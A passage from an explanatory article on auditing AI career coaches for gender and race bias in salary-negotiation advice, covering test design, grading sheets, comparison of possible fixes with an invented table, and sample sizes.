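OpenAI may have since stopped publishing results from this test. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors and alignment at length, but it appears to have no section on bias, and it does not cite the 2024 paper. OpenAI may still run the test internally.

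Claims about AI bias can also refer to political bias. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported a 30% reduction in political bias compared with earlier models, but we can infer little from this about which users a model advises to ask for equity.

### Tests that go beyond matched requests

A coach that ignores everything users say about themselves will treat women and men the same. To catch such a coach, the auditor can add a preference to the matched requests, such as "I care most about equity and I'm happy to work in the office", and count how often equity reaches the top three. If it does so for 90% of men and 70% of women, the coach is serving the women worse, even if equity moved up both lists. The auditor should also test the opposite case, a man who says he cares most about parental leave. Jiang and colleagues found that models were worse at guessing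 preferences that went against a stereotype, so these cases deserve the most attention. Putting the preference in an earlier conversation would show whether the coach remembers it.

Questions about discrimination need a different standard, because the true answer depends on the group. The auditor can write a marking sheet for each question in advance. For a woman who asks whether negotiating will count against her, the sheet could list the main points of the sample answer above. A Black candidate's question needs its own sheet, based on the much more limited evidence about race. The auditor should count denials of the risk separately from exaggerations of it, because an average score could make a coach that does both look balanced. Some questions should also contain a mistake, such as the claim that women hardly ever negotiate, to test whether the coach corrects it.

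The last danger is that a developer closes the gap by lowering everyone's figure. Eloundou and colleagues note that a chatbot has no name bias if it never answers. The table gives an invented example with two possible fixes.

| Average opening ask | No cue | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | $150,000 | $145,000 | $152,000 |
| Fix A | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Fix B | $140,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |

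Both fixes remove the $7,000 gap. Fix A raises women's figures by $5,000 and lowers men's by $2,000, while Fix B lowers women's by $5,000 and men's by $12,000. An audit that reported only the gap would score the two fixes equally, so it should also report each group's average before and after. A lower figure is not always worse advice, because an employer may dismiss an unrealistic request. The auditor should therefore compare the figures with advertised pay ranges and have the experts rate them.

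### Do simple fixes work?

Born and colleagues tested no fixes and call interventions the most consequential direction for future work. Fixes have mostly been tested on other tasks, with mixed results. Cohen and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to ignore location or age only partly removed the effect of those details, and Yan and colleagues found that a similar instruction sometimes increased stereotyping. Instructions to be unbiased can also make models deny real differences between groups.

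The way a product introduces personal details may matter too. Eloundou and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high when the user's name was in memory as when it was in custom instructions. ChatGPT introduces custom instructions with a note that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests and that the model should acknowledge it only when it is directly related. That note might explain the lower rates, but the two features differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test the note separately. Such a test would be easy to run on coaching requests.

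Hiding the user's name is even easier. ChatGPT had access to a name in only about 15% of chats in 2024, and users could delete it from memory. But models can also respond to the way people speak or write. Hiding information can backfire, as it did for women who left out their pronouns in the audit by Geiger and colleagues.

Giving a coach better information may work better than telling it what to ignore. Giving it an advertised pay range might narrow the gap as much as a previous salary did in the audit by Salinas and colleagues, without carrying past underpayment forward. But it would not correct a biased list of employment terms, and Born and colleagues stress that tests of any fix must cover those terms as well as salary.

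Testing a fix takes more answers than finding a gap. To measure how much the fix changes the gap, the auditor needs four sets of answers, for women and men with and without the fix. With a standard deviation of $10,000, detecting a $1,000 change in the gap takes about 3,140 answers per set, or 12,560 in all. Detecting a fix that halves a $1,000 gap would take about 50,000 in all, fewer than the 80,000 requests in the four-model experiment.
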